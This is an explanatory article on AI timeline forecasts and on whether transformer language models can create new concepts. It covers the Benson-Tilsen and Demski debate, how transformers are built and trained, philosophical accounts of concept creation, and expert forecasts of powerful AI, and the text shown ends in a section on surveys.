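# AI Timelines and Whether Transformer Language Models Can Create New Concepts

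## What is being forecast, and how a transformer language model learns

An AI timeline is a forecast of when a defined kind of powerful artificial intelligence will arrive, usually given as a probability distribution over arrival dates. Published timelines differ by decades, partly because forecasters disagree about whether transformer language models, the neural networks inside ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can form new concepts. Some think the models already can, or soon will. Others think they only use and combine the concepts in their training data, so powerful AI will require ideas that nobody has had yet.

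Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski have debated this more fully than most. Both have done research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Benson-Tilsen argued for long timelines in a 2023 post, and the two debated the question in writing in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (Benson-Tilsen and Demski, 2025). They agreed that the models of the time did poorly on truly novel problems and needed far more data than a person does to learn the same thing, though neither had yet seen the mathematical proofs of 2026. Benson-Tilsen thinks these weaknesses fit his broader view that a strong mind depends on several ideas about algorithms. He argues that evolution found these ideas through a long and rich search, and that there is no strong evidence that AI companies have most of them. Demski attributes the weaknesses to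 size and training. He thinks language models are already "a little bit creative", will become more so, and could speed up AI research a great deal in the meantime. Benson-Tilsen could not see how any of that led to Demski's figure of 60 percent by 2030.

### The targets

Benson-Tilsen and Demski use different terms for what they are forecasting. Benson-Tilsen uses "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, for a system that reshapes the world the way humanity did, by learning how to work things out, using that ability to work out a great deal, and so learning to build powerful artifacts. He thinks a narrow program that only searched through arrangements of atoms and found a way to manufacture with atomic precision could be just as dangerous, but he would not call it AGI. Demski prefers to use "AGI" for the fairly general AI that already exists, and "ASI", or artificial superintelligence,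 for "the really dangerous thing that can do almost anything better than humans can". So Demski can say that AGI is here and Benson-Tilsen can say that it may be decades away without contradicting each other. The term "powerful AI" can cover all these systems, as long as each forecast comes with its own definition.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its Chief AGI Scientist, told the company's podcast that a "minimal AGI" can "at least do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". The Decoder's article *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* places this at the bottom of Legg's scale. Full AGI comes next and covers the whole range of human cognition, including rare achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony. Superintelligence lies beyond that. Under Legg's proposed test for AGI, a system must first pass every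 typical human cognitive task. Teams of people with access to all its details must then search for months without finding a weak point.

Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, has a more demanding definition of AGI. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he defines AGI as the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it, in which a system is trained only on what people knew up to 1911 and must then derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Very few humans could pass. A machine might therefore reach Legg's minimal AGI years before it reached Hassabis's AGI, so the two men's forecasts can differ just because they define AGI differently.

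OpenAI has a narrower target, an automated AI researcher. The company describes this as a system that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the study of how to make AI do what people intend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached an earlier milestone, the "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. An automated researcher that was poor at everything except machine learning might fail Legg's test badly. It might still matter more to a timeline than a system that passed, because its work would go into building better AI.

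Superintelligence is at the far end of the range, and Benson-Tilsen's AGI is closer to it than to Legg's minimal version. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) treats superintelligence as the stage after AGI and lists four ways to reach it: larger models and more data, a change of technological paradigm, better coordination among AI agents, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own successors.

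Some of the confusion arises because the term "AGI" covers both performance and breadth. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Legg and colleagues, 2023) proposed grading systems on each separately. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, as Musser (2026) points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

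People disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, is AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, counts a system as AGI if it is general, a definition Astra easily meets. He told Musser that machines crossed that line when they "started to have language". Two weeks after Astra's release, Legg called it premature to say that anyone had achieved AGI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. In the DeepMind Institute's launch essay, Legg and his fellow directors wrote that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks, and failing one such task is enough to fail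 Legg's test. The directors also conceded that the technology lacks consistency and creativity, according to the French site Developpez.com in *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind* (2026).

### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

A transformer language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Researchers at Google introduced the design in 2017. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is small by present standards but shares its basic design with its successors.

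First, software cuts the text into tokens, which are short pieces such as a common word, part of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, which is a list of numbers (12,288 in GPT-3). It also needs information about each token's position to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". At this stage the vector for "case" is the same whether the text is about a violin or a lawsuit.

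Attention is the operation that brings in the context. From the vector at each position the model computes three new ones: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and at every earlier one, by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. A larger total means a closer match. The model then converts these scores into weights that sum to one:

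weight of token j = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) ÷ Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ / √d)

Here q is the query, kⱼ is the key of token j, and d is the number of entries in each key vector. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing too large. The model then averages the value vectors using these weights and adds the result to the vector it started with.

Suppose the text so far is "Marie put the violin in its case because it", and the model is processing the last word. For simplicity, assume that only three earlier words matter, with scores of 2 for "violin", 1 for "case" and 0 for "Marie". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The vector for "it" now carries mostly information about the violin. A real model runs many such comparisons in parallel, and each can capture a different relation between words.

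After attention, a small network processes the vector at each position separately. Attention and this network together make up a layer, and the model has many layers, 96 in GPT-3. Each layer has its own weights, which are the adjustable numbers used throughout the model's calculations. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights in total. From the last layer's vector, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula. The surrounding software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the whole calculation again to get the next token. The number of layers is fixed, so the calculation for each token has the same number of successive steps.

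### How developers train it

The weights start out random, and so do the predictions. In pre-training, developers feed the model enormous amounts of text and score it on the probability p it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is −ln p, which is about 4.6 when p is 0.01 and 0.69 when p is 0.5. A procedure called gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the penalty, then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the penalty. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. The model learns grammar and geography without anyone entering the rules or facts, because they help it predict the next token. This is why Agüera y Arcas regards next-word prediction as a special task, unlike chess.

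Developers normally freeze a model's weights once training ends, so conversations with users don't change them. The model can still pick up a task from the text it is given, an ability researchers call in-context learning. Given the lines "mip becomes pim" and "tac becomes cat", followed by "rolf becomes", a current model will continue with "flor", having inferred the rule from two examples. Once those lines are removed from its input, the model retains nothing of them. Continual learning would instead produce lasting changes in a system's knowledge while people are using it.

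Demski says in the debate that a model trained only by pre-training is limited, at best, to what humans can produce a lot of data for. He describes two later additions to pre-training as ways of raising that limit.

One is learning from human ratings. People compare the model's answers and mark which are better, a second network learns to predict those marks, and developers adjust the language model's weights so that its answers score higher. OpenAI used this method to turn its GPT models into ChatGPT in November 2022. The model is now limited by people's ability to recognize a good answer, which is higher than their ability to write one. Demski adds that the actual limit is lower, because the second network copies human judgment imperfectly and raters often work in a hurry.

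The other addition, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, builds on written chains of reasoning. Researchers had noticed that a model does better on many problems if it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This is partly because each token the model writes becomes input for the next pass through its layers, so a long chain of reasoning allows far more successive steps of computation than a single prediction does. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers collect problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a sum with a known result or a program that must pass certain tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem, writing out its reasoning. Training then makes the reasoning in the successful attempts more likely and, in many versions, the reasoning in the failed ones less likely. OpenAI released its first model of this type, o1, in September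 2024.

No human has to judge the reasoning or to have written anything like it. This makes the method different from imitation, and people who are optimistic that models can create new concepts rely on that difference. But the model can be rewarded only for attempts it produces, so the method has to start from things the pre-trained model will at least occasionally try. It also trains the model directly only on problems with checkable answers. Demski expects some of the improvement to carry over to other work, and he notes that the resulting models do perform better on many tasks.

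Companies now run most of their strongest models as agents. The model writes a command, such as to search the web or run a program. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This cycle repeats, sometimes for hours. An agent can keep notes in a file and reread them later, which gives it a kind of memory even though its weights don't change. It can also hand parts of a job to other copies of the model.

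### Architecture, training method and system

When a model fails at something, the cause may be its architecture, its training method or the system it runs in. The architecture is the structure of the network, including tokens, attention and a fixed stack of layers. The training method is the procedure and data used to set the weights. The system is everything around the trained model, including its tools, its stored notes and the software that passes text in and out. "Current methods" means today's combination of the three, in which developers pre-train transformers on large datasets, train them further by reinforcement learning and run them as agents with tools.

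The software around a model can greatly affect its performance. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that places an agent in unfamiliar game-like environments, where it must work out the goal for itself. The AGI Society reports that the same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7 percent with the standard testing software and 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Someone who saw only the lower score might have blamed the transformer for failures caused by the software.

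Both sides of the debate use the word "architecture" loosely. Benson-Tilsen writes of the "total Architecture of current AIs", which seems to include training as well as the network. Demski lists human ratings and verifiable rewards among "architectural improvements", although both change how developers train a transformer. Separating the network from its training makes their arguments easier to assess. Benson-Tilsen's complaint that mathematicians rarely write down their false starts concerns the training data. A limit on what a fixed number of layers can compute concerns the architecture, though long written reasoning partly overcomes it. Developers choose to freeze a model's weights and could in principle keep training it while people use it, so the freezing doesn't come from the attention mechanism or the layers.

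The diagnosis matters for a timeline because some repairs take much longer than others. Engineers can rewrite the software around a model in weeks. Demski counts two major changes in training methods in four years, and he expects more, at an increasing pace. Benson-Tilsen thinks the missing pieces are rarer ideas, of a kind most researchers never have, and nobody can predict when those will come.

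## What it means to create a concept

Creating a concept means forming a new, reusable idea that lets its holder state, explain or solve things they could not before. Much good intellectual work does not involve creating concepts. The ideas that Benson-Tilsen thinks AI still lacks would be new concepts, and the dispute over timelines depends partly on whether language models could come up with such ideas themselves.

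Prime numbers are the whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. Whoever first separated them from the other numbers created a concept, because people could then say that every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in just one way, and could use this in problems about fractions and, much later, in designing codes. People who already have the concept can do new things with it without creating another. A student who works out that 101 is prime learns a new fact, Euclid proved a new theorem when he showed that the primes never run out, and a teacher who calls them "unbreakable numbers" coins a phrase. A proof may contain a new concept if the prover had to invent one, but a theorem can be new and very hard to prove without requiring a new concept.

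Recombination puts existing concepts together without adding a new one. Anyone who understands "purple" and "accordion" understands "purple accordion" at once, and gains nothing from the phrase except a way to talk about purple accordions. A combination becomes a new concept when its holder can think with it as a unit, without going back through the definition each time. An idea can therefore be new even if old words are enough to define it. Primes, for example, can be defined using only the ideas of whole number and division. The philosopher Toby Ord remarks in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (Ord, 2024) that one could explain Darwin's theory using only words from the King James Bible, although the idea of evolution goes well beyond the ideas found there.

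### New to whom?

Benson-Tilsen calls an idea originary if the person who has it came up with it rather than copying it from someone else. An originary idea need not be novel, since other people may have had it first. For example, he argues that children mostly learn to think of chairs on their own, rather than by copying the concept, and then attach the word "chair" to an idea they already have. Each child's idea is originary, even though countless children have had it before. He thinks language models don't learn this way, and that people who ask whether AGI is near are really asking about the ability to gain ideas originarily.

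Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist, made nearly the same distinction in *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009). She calls an idea P-creative, for "psychological", if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative, for "historical", if nobody has had it before. She thinks a theory of creativity should concentrate on P-creativity, because every H-creative idea is also P-creative. She also requires a creative idea to be valuable, as do many definitions discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, since a random string of letters may be new but worthless. A concept is valuable in this sense if it is useful.

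The distinction is hard to apply to language models because they are trained on so much text. A model that talks sensibly about chairs could have taken the whole idea from that text. An idea that is new in history is the best evidence that a model can have originary ideas, because the model could not have copied it. A rediscovery would be equally good evidence if we could be sure that the model had never been exposed to the idea.

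### Combining, exploring and transforming

Boden also sorts creativity by how it happens. Combinational creativity combines familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity works within an accepted style of thinking, such as a theory of molecules or a school of painting, and produces things that the rules allow but nobody has yet made. Transformational creativity changes one of the rules. If the rule is that all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms, exploration cannot lead to a ring. The chemist Kekulé proposed that the string in benzene closes into a ring, which opened up aromatic chemistry for chemists to explore for many years.

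Of Boden's processes, transformation is the closest to creating a concept, but knowing which process produced an idea doesn't settle whether the idea is a new concept. Boden concedes that there is no sharp line between exploration and transformation, because any change of rule, however trivial, permits something that was impossible before, and someone has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental. A combination can also become a working concept. Once Harvey thought of the heart as a pump, he could estimate how much blood it moved in half an hour, which was far more than the body could make from food in that time.

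### Leaving the line

Ord tries to describe the more radical step geometrically. Suppose a surveyor has measured the temperature at several points along a straight road. Estimating it between two measured points is interpolation. Estimating it farther along the road than the last measured point is extrapolation. Ord uses a third term, hyperpolation, for estimating it in a field beside the road.

His exact definitions use weighted sums of the data points, with weights that add up to 1. If the measurements are at kilometre 0 and kilometre 10, then kilometre 4 is 0.6 of the first point plus 0.4 of the second. This is interpolation, because all the weights lie between 0 and 1. Kilometre 15 is −0.5 of the first plus 1.5 of the second, which is extrapolation because the weights fall outside that range. No choice of weights gives a point in the field. The same definitions work in any number of dimensions.

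Ord gives an example in which measurements on the road suggest the shape of the field. It starts with a hyperbola, h = √(x² + 1), whose height is 1 at x = 0 and about 2.24 at x = 2. The 1 in the formula looks arbitrary. Replacing it with y², where y measures distance in a second direction, gives √(x² + y²), the distance from a central point. Plotted as a height, this distance forms a cone, and the original curve is the slice through it at y = 1. Similarly, a lamp close to a wall casts a hyperbola of light, and someone who sees it can work out the cone of light that fills the room. At x = 0, y = 2, the cone predicts a height of 2, whereas sliding the curve sideways unchanged would predict 1. Infinitely many other surfaces also contain the curve, so the data can't prove that the cone is right, but Ord prefers it because it is simpler than the curve.

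Ord connects this with Boden's transformational creativity, which Boden has described elsewhere as altering, adding or deleting the dimensions of a conceptual space. But the cone example doesn't fully match it, because somebody has already pointed out the second direction and the solver only has to fill it in, whereas Kekulé had to realize that the shape of the string could vary. Ord allows for a broader version, in which a function of one variable becomes a function of two. This is closer to creating a concept because the solver must also find the missing variable.

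The geometry also shows that the common complaint that language models "only interpolate" is false if taken literally. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) explains that, as the number of dimensions grows, the chance that a new example falls in the region enclosed by the old ones shrinks toward zero, unless the number of examples grows exponentially. A point lies in that region only if it isn't extreme in any direction compared with the others, and a photograph made of thousands of pixel values has many directions in which it could be extreme. A model that recognizes an ordinary new photograph of a cat has therefore usually extrapolated in this sense, but nobody would credit it with creating a new concept.

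### Fodor's circle and Carey's reply

According to the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), the deepest creativity involves thinking something one "couldn't have thought before". The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued for decades that nobody could learn to do this.

*The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) explains Fodor's argument with a standard kind of experiment. A psychologist shows someone a series of shapes, calls some of them "daxes", and waits for them to work out that a dax is anything small or red. Fodor said the person has learned which idea goes with the word. To test the hypothesis that daxes are the small or red things, the person must already be able to think "small or red". *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo* (Deigan, 2021) states the argument in general form. To learn a concept by testing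 hypotheses, a learner must consider a hypothesis that uses the concept. A learner who can do that can already think with the concept, and so already has it.

Fodor's argument may seem minor for "small or red", since the learner still has to put the parts together, but he also claimed that most everyday concepts have no parts. He reviewed attempts to define ordinary words in simpler terms and judged that nearly all of them had failed. He reasoned that concepts that can't be assembled must in some sense be innate and triggered by experience, and he accepted this even for "carburetor". In 2008 he went further and said that the notion of learning a concept was confused. The argument also applies to machines. Rule and Piantadosi note that a neural network's structure determines in advance every setting its weights could take, and training only selects among those settings.

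Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, replies that children do acquire concepts they could not express before, and her example is the exact whole numbers. Carey (2004), in *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts*, starts with two abilities that infants have before they can speak. One is a rough sense of quantity. Infants of about seven months who are bored with pictures of 8 dots take an interest when the number changes to 16, but they can't tell 8 from 12. The other is the ability to keep track of up to three individual objects. Infants who watch three objects go into a box will reach in for exactly three. If they watch four go in and take one out, they don't keep reaching for the rest. Neither ability is enough to represent exactly seven.

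Two-year-olds then learn to recite "one, two, three, four, five" much as they learn "eeny, meeny, miney, mo". At first the words are placeholders with an order and almost no meaning. A child at this stage hands over one penny when asked for one, but grabs a handful when asked for two or five. Six to nine months later the child has learned what "two" means, and some months after that, "three". Carey is interested in the next step, when the child notices that moving to the next word in the list is like adding one more object to a set, and concludes that if any number word stands for *n* things, the next word stands for *n* + 1. Now "five" means one more than four, and so on up the list.

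Children behave differently after this step. If an experimenter asks for four objects, gets the wrong number and has the child count them, a child who has grasped counting will add or remove objects as needed. Younger children almost always add more, even if they have just counted to six.

Carey calls the process bootstrapping. In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014), she agrees with Fodor that most everyday concepts have no definition in simpler terms. But she denies that all learning is hypothesis testing, since an animal that falls ill after eating a new food learns to avoid it without weighing alternatives. She also denies that a learner can build new concepts only by logically combining old ones. The philosopher Georges Rey had objected that the children possessed the number concepts all along and merely came to use them. Carey answers that if "possessing" a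 concept means being able to end up with it eventually, then everyone was born possessing "quark" and "democracy", which no one in the debate would deny.

Carey's account of number is disputed. Her Harvard colleague Spelke (2011), in *Quinian bootstrapping or Fodorian combination?*, uses the same integer concepts to give reasons for doubting it, and considers other ways in which language and symbols might help people acquire new concepts. But even if Spelke is right, Fodor's argument is a poor guide to language models. It would show that neither machines nor human scientists can learn a concept, so it can't distinguish between them.

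Rule and Piantadosi offer a better criterion for when a concept is new. A general-purpose computer can in principle carry out any computation, and they argue that the human mind can too, so neither can gain expressive power. But both have limited memory and time. For example, a mind that can combine at most five symbols at once cannot directly form an idea that takes six. If it first groups three of the symbols and names the group, then does the same with the other three, it can form the idea by combining the two names. Its expressive power in principle is the same, but it can now think something it could not think before, and this practical sense is the one that matters for concept creation.

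A learner can also escape the circle by chance. Deigan describes a woman who happens to draw number 58 from a bag of 10,000 numbered balls. She had no ability to draw that ball, since she couldn't do it again on request. A learner that generates hypotheses partly at random may likewise hit on one it could not reliably have thought of, then test it and keep it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works somewhat like this, because the model makes many varied attempts and training strengthens the ones that work.

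Rule and Piantadosi also propose measuring the degree to which a learner possesses a concept as the total information needed to specify the concept minus the information the learner still has to get from outside. They illustrate this with the text of *The Hobbit*, which contains about 587,000 bits. A word processor with one unlabelled button for each of the book's 4,850 or so sentences would need about 52,000 more bits from the user, to press the buttons in the right order. It therefore already has about 91 percent of the book, while an ordinary keyboard has almost none of it. Similarly, when a language model produces a striking idea, one can ask how much of it came from the prompt. The measure doesn't separate what a model worked out from what it memorized, so the training data need to be checked separately.

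### Four hard cases

A language model shown two lists, one of red things smaller than a microwave and one of things that are bigger or not red, can work out the rule and sort a new item. It has learned something from examples, but the rule only combines concepts it already had, as "purple accordion" does. If the model is told that an object belongs in the first list, it can conclude only that the object is red and smaller than a microwave.

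A short script could print definitions of the form "a topological space in which every subset with property P also has property Q". A topological space is a set of points with a rule about which collections of points count as open. With 50 properties to choose from, the script would print 2,450 definitions, and a few might be new and useful. Mathematicians do study spaces in which every compact subset is closed, where "compact" and "closed" are two standard properties. But the script would print that definition just as it prints the useless ones, and do nothing further with it. Whoever reads the list and sees which definition will simplify a proof has done the important part. A program that also tried the definitions in proofs and kept the ones that helped would have a much stronger claim to having created a concept.

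Curvature is a concept on any reasonable view. For a circle it is 1 divided by the radius, so a bend in a road with a radius of 50 metres has a curvature of 0.02 per metre, and a gentler bend with a radius of 100 metres has a curvature of 0.01 per metre. Any other smooth curve has the same curvature at each point as the circle that fits it best there. For a surface, one can multiply the curvatures in the directions where it bends most and least. A tube bends around its circumference but not along its length, so the product is zero, as it is for a flat sheet, which is why paper rolls up without creasing. For a sphere of radius R the product is 1/R². Bending a surface without stretching it never changes the product, so no flat map of the Earth can show all distances to scale. Each of these definitions uses ideas that mathematicians already had. If a model had been the first to propose one of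 them, it would be unreasonable to call the result mere recombination, because the idea made it possible to explain so much else.

Angular momentum shows most clearly what having a concept adds to being able to calculate. A 2 kg ball circles on a string, 3 metres from the centre, at 4 metres per second. Someone draws the string in until the ball is 1.5 metres from the centre, and it speeds up to 8 metres per second. A learner who knows about mass, distance and speed could compute all sorts of things here. Most of them change:

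| Quantity | At 3 m | At 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Mass × speed | 2 × 4 = 8 | 2 × 8 = 16 |
| Energy of motion (½ × mass × speed²) | ½ × 2 × 16 = 16 | ½ × 2 × 64 = 64 |
| Mass × radius × speed | 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 | 2 × 1.5 × 8 = 24 |

Having the concept takes more than calculating 24 twice. The learner has to notice that this quantity stays the same and use it, for instance to predict that at 2 metres the ball will move at 6 metres per second. The learner also has to find the quantity elsewhere, such as in the Earth's orbit. The Earth moves at about 30.3 kilometres per second when it is nearest the Sun, at 147.1 million kilometres, and at about 29.3 when it is farthest away, at 152.1 million. Distance times speed comes to about 4,457 in both places. In between, the product is slightly off because the Earth is also moving a little toward the Sun or away from it. A learner who has the concept, unlike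 one who has memorized a formula for balls on strings, can correct for this by counting only the part of the speed at right angles to the line to the Sun.

Even this clear case is less clear historically. Physicists worked out much about angular momentum before they had the cross product, which textbooks now use to define it. This complicates the proposal to delete angular momentum from a model's training data and see whether the model finds it.

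### Is it all recombination?

Some optimists about current methods reject the distinction. They think creativity is recombination plus good search, and that brilliant people simply hold more in mind at once, start with better ideas to combine, and search in better places.

At some level of description, any idea a computer could represent must be an arrangement of simple parts. Rule and Piantadosi cite Rule 110, a system in which a row of black and white squares changes according to eight simple rules. With the right starting row, it can carry out any computation, so any such idea can be represented as an arrangement of squares. Every book is likewise an arrangement of letters, but knowing this doesn't help anyone write a good one.

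Concepts can be combined in too many ways to check them all. A stock of 1,000 concepts gives 499,500 pairs, which a program could check in under six days at one per second, but about 8.25 trillion sets of five, which would take some 260,000 years. Boden observed that a computer can easily combine stored ideas "until kingdom come", but that the hard part is making many of the combinations worth having. She attributed the human advantage to a rich store of knowledge about the world, which no program had in 2009. Language models now have an enormous store of such knowledge, so part of that obstacle is gone.

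In *AI Daydreaming*, the essayist Gwern describes how a model might run such a search. The model would repeatedly draw a pair of concepts from memory and look for a connection between them. A second model would discard the poor results, and the good ones would be added to memory for use in later pairs. Gwern expects few good connections and a substantial cost, which he calls a "daydreaming tax".

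We can accept the objection and still ask how well language models search. If creativity is recombination plus an efficient way of finding the right pieces, language models may lack that efficient way of finding them. Whether their search is already good enough in practice is an empirical question.

The objection also leaves out how a new concept can shorten later searches. Suppose that three of the 1,000 concepts are useful together, and the searcher combines them into a single unit. A solution that needed those three and two others is now a set of three: the new unit and the two others. There are about 167 million sets of three, and checking them all at one per second takes a little over five years, compared with 260,000 years for sets of five. Gwern's loop depends on the same effect, because it returns its discoveries to memory. A system that only recombined a fixed stock of concepts would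 fall increasingly behind one that kept adding to its stock, even if both could in principle reach the same ideas.

### What a case must show

A claim that an AI system has created a concept therefore has to meet four conditions.

1. The system arrived at the idea itself. It did not copy the idea from its training data, and the prompt did not supply most of it.
2. The system picked the idea out as worth keeping. A person who finds one good definition among thousands of printed ones has made the selection for it.
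3. With the idea, the system can state, explain or solve something that it could not handle before with the same memory and time.
4. The system can use the idea on problems unlike the one that first called for it, and can adjust it where it doesn't quite fit.

A child who works out what chairs are can meet all four conditions, even though the idea is thousands of years old. Being the first in history to have an idea is useful evidence for the first condition, but no more than that. An idea can still count as a new concept if someone can define it in familiar words, or if the system never named it. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and a system may do well on some and badly on others. For example, it may invent a device that solves one problem and never use it again.

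A model with frozen weights may form an idea during a long piece of work and lose it when its context is cleared. If it used the idea on several different problems before then, it met the fourth condition for as long as the idea lasted. Keeping the idea permanently requires continual learning, but a system could create concepts without it.

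## Estimates of when powerful AI will arrive

As of late 2026, the earliest estimates put some form of powerful AI in 2027, and the latest, from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, puts it in 2116. Some of that gap comes from different definitions, and some from the age of the estimates. Forecasts from 2023 predate reasoning models, and those from mid-2025 predate the first time an AI system solved a famous open problem in mathematics. The rest is real disagreement, much of it about abilities that current systems have not clearly shown.

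Most forecasters have moved toward earlier dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from early 2026, found that expert estimates had shifted over five years from mid-century toward the near term. At that point, prediction markets and models based on computing power centred on the 2030s. Several well-known forecasters revised their estimates again in November.

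### Forecasts for the next few years

When Tsvi Benson-Tilsen opened his debate with Demski in 2025, he understood Demski to put about 50 percent on "fast unbounded recursively self-improving general intelligence" by 2029. Demski's estimate of 60 percent by 2030 is consistent with that. He holds this forecast loosely. He says his median date for superintelligence is decades away after he talks with Benson-Tilsen, but less than ten years away after he talks with Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI. OpenAI's o1 moved him toward shorter timelines because it showed that companies could change their methods when the old ones stopped producing gains.

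Legg has named 2028 as his even-odds date for more than a decade. The news site Digg reported that on November 25, 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50 percent, and provisionally at 65 percent. According to Kanchwala's article of October 2026, Hassabis expects AGI in two to three years, so in late 2028 or 2029. The two dates are close, but Hassabis is forecasting a much more capable machine, one that could pass his Einstein Test. A machine that passed the test would almost certainly have created concepts, so his forecast implies that machines will be able to create them before 2030.

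OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It attached no probability to this goal, though it has already reached its research-intern milestone. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, made the bolder prediction that what it calls powerful AI would arrive by early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for making a prediction, tried to make that prediction specific enough to be proven wrong, and judged it unlikely to come true.

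The most detailed forecasts of short timelines come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that Kokotajlo leads. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over coding early in 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. The group considered 2027 the single most likely year, though many readers took it to be the median. A forecast with a long tail of late dates has a median later than its most likely year, and Kokotajlo's median was 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

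The group's forecasts then moved later before moving earlier again. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 for an "automated coder", meaning AI that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using for software. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028, and an August update moved it slightly earlier still. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that every forecaster in the group now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. A company with such a system would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers with no AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

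Others made smaller changes that autumn. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) estimated the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. If nobody slows development, however, he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He warned that some people were overreacting and should have revised their views months earlier. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. In mid-2025, he had given even odds for 2032 to a weaker AI, one that learns on the job as a person does.

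### Longer forecasts

In 2023, Benson-Tilsen estimated a 3 to 10 percent chance that AGI, by his demanding definition, would arrive in the next 10 to 15 years, and another 40 to 45 percent chance that it would arrive in the roughly 45 years after that. His median was around 2075, but he warned readers not to take the numbers too seriously. He has since said that his median is after 2035, so it is unclear how far it has moved.

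Benson-Tilsen suggested building such a forecast from Erlang distributions, which describe how long it takes for a fixed number of random events to happen. In this case, the events are discoveries of missing ideas. Suppose AGI needs three more ideas, and people find one per decade on average. The chance of finding all three within ten years is then about 8 percent, and the median wait is about 27 years. If only one idea is missing, the chance within ten years rises to 63 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but by the same reasoning, someone who expects several missing ideas can give a low chance to the next decade without thinking AGI is impossible. Benson-Tilsen also added a long tail to account for disasters that halt research and the possibility that the problem is just very hard.

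Other well-known sceptics of language models mostly give earlier dates than his. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wrote in October 2024 that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, and possibly much longer. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, has for years given a one-in-four chance by 2030 and even odds by 2040. In September 2025 he told Patel that language models were a dead end because they don't learn from their own experience. His fairly early dates are consistent with that view as long as he expects a better method to appear soon.

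Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, partly because agents could not yet learn continually. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, had cut his estimate that summer from about ten years to about five. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet in 2022 that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2029. Todd (2026) recalls in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that Marcus also dismissed as "pure fantasy" a July 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, about AI's progress in mathematics. Schmidt turned out to be right. All these sceptics spoke before the mathematical results of 2026.

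### Surveys, panels and prediction platforms

Surveys cover a wider range of opinion than a list of famous people's predictions. The median respondent in Müller and Bostrom's survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

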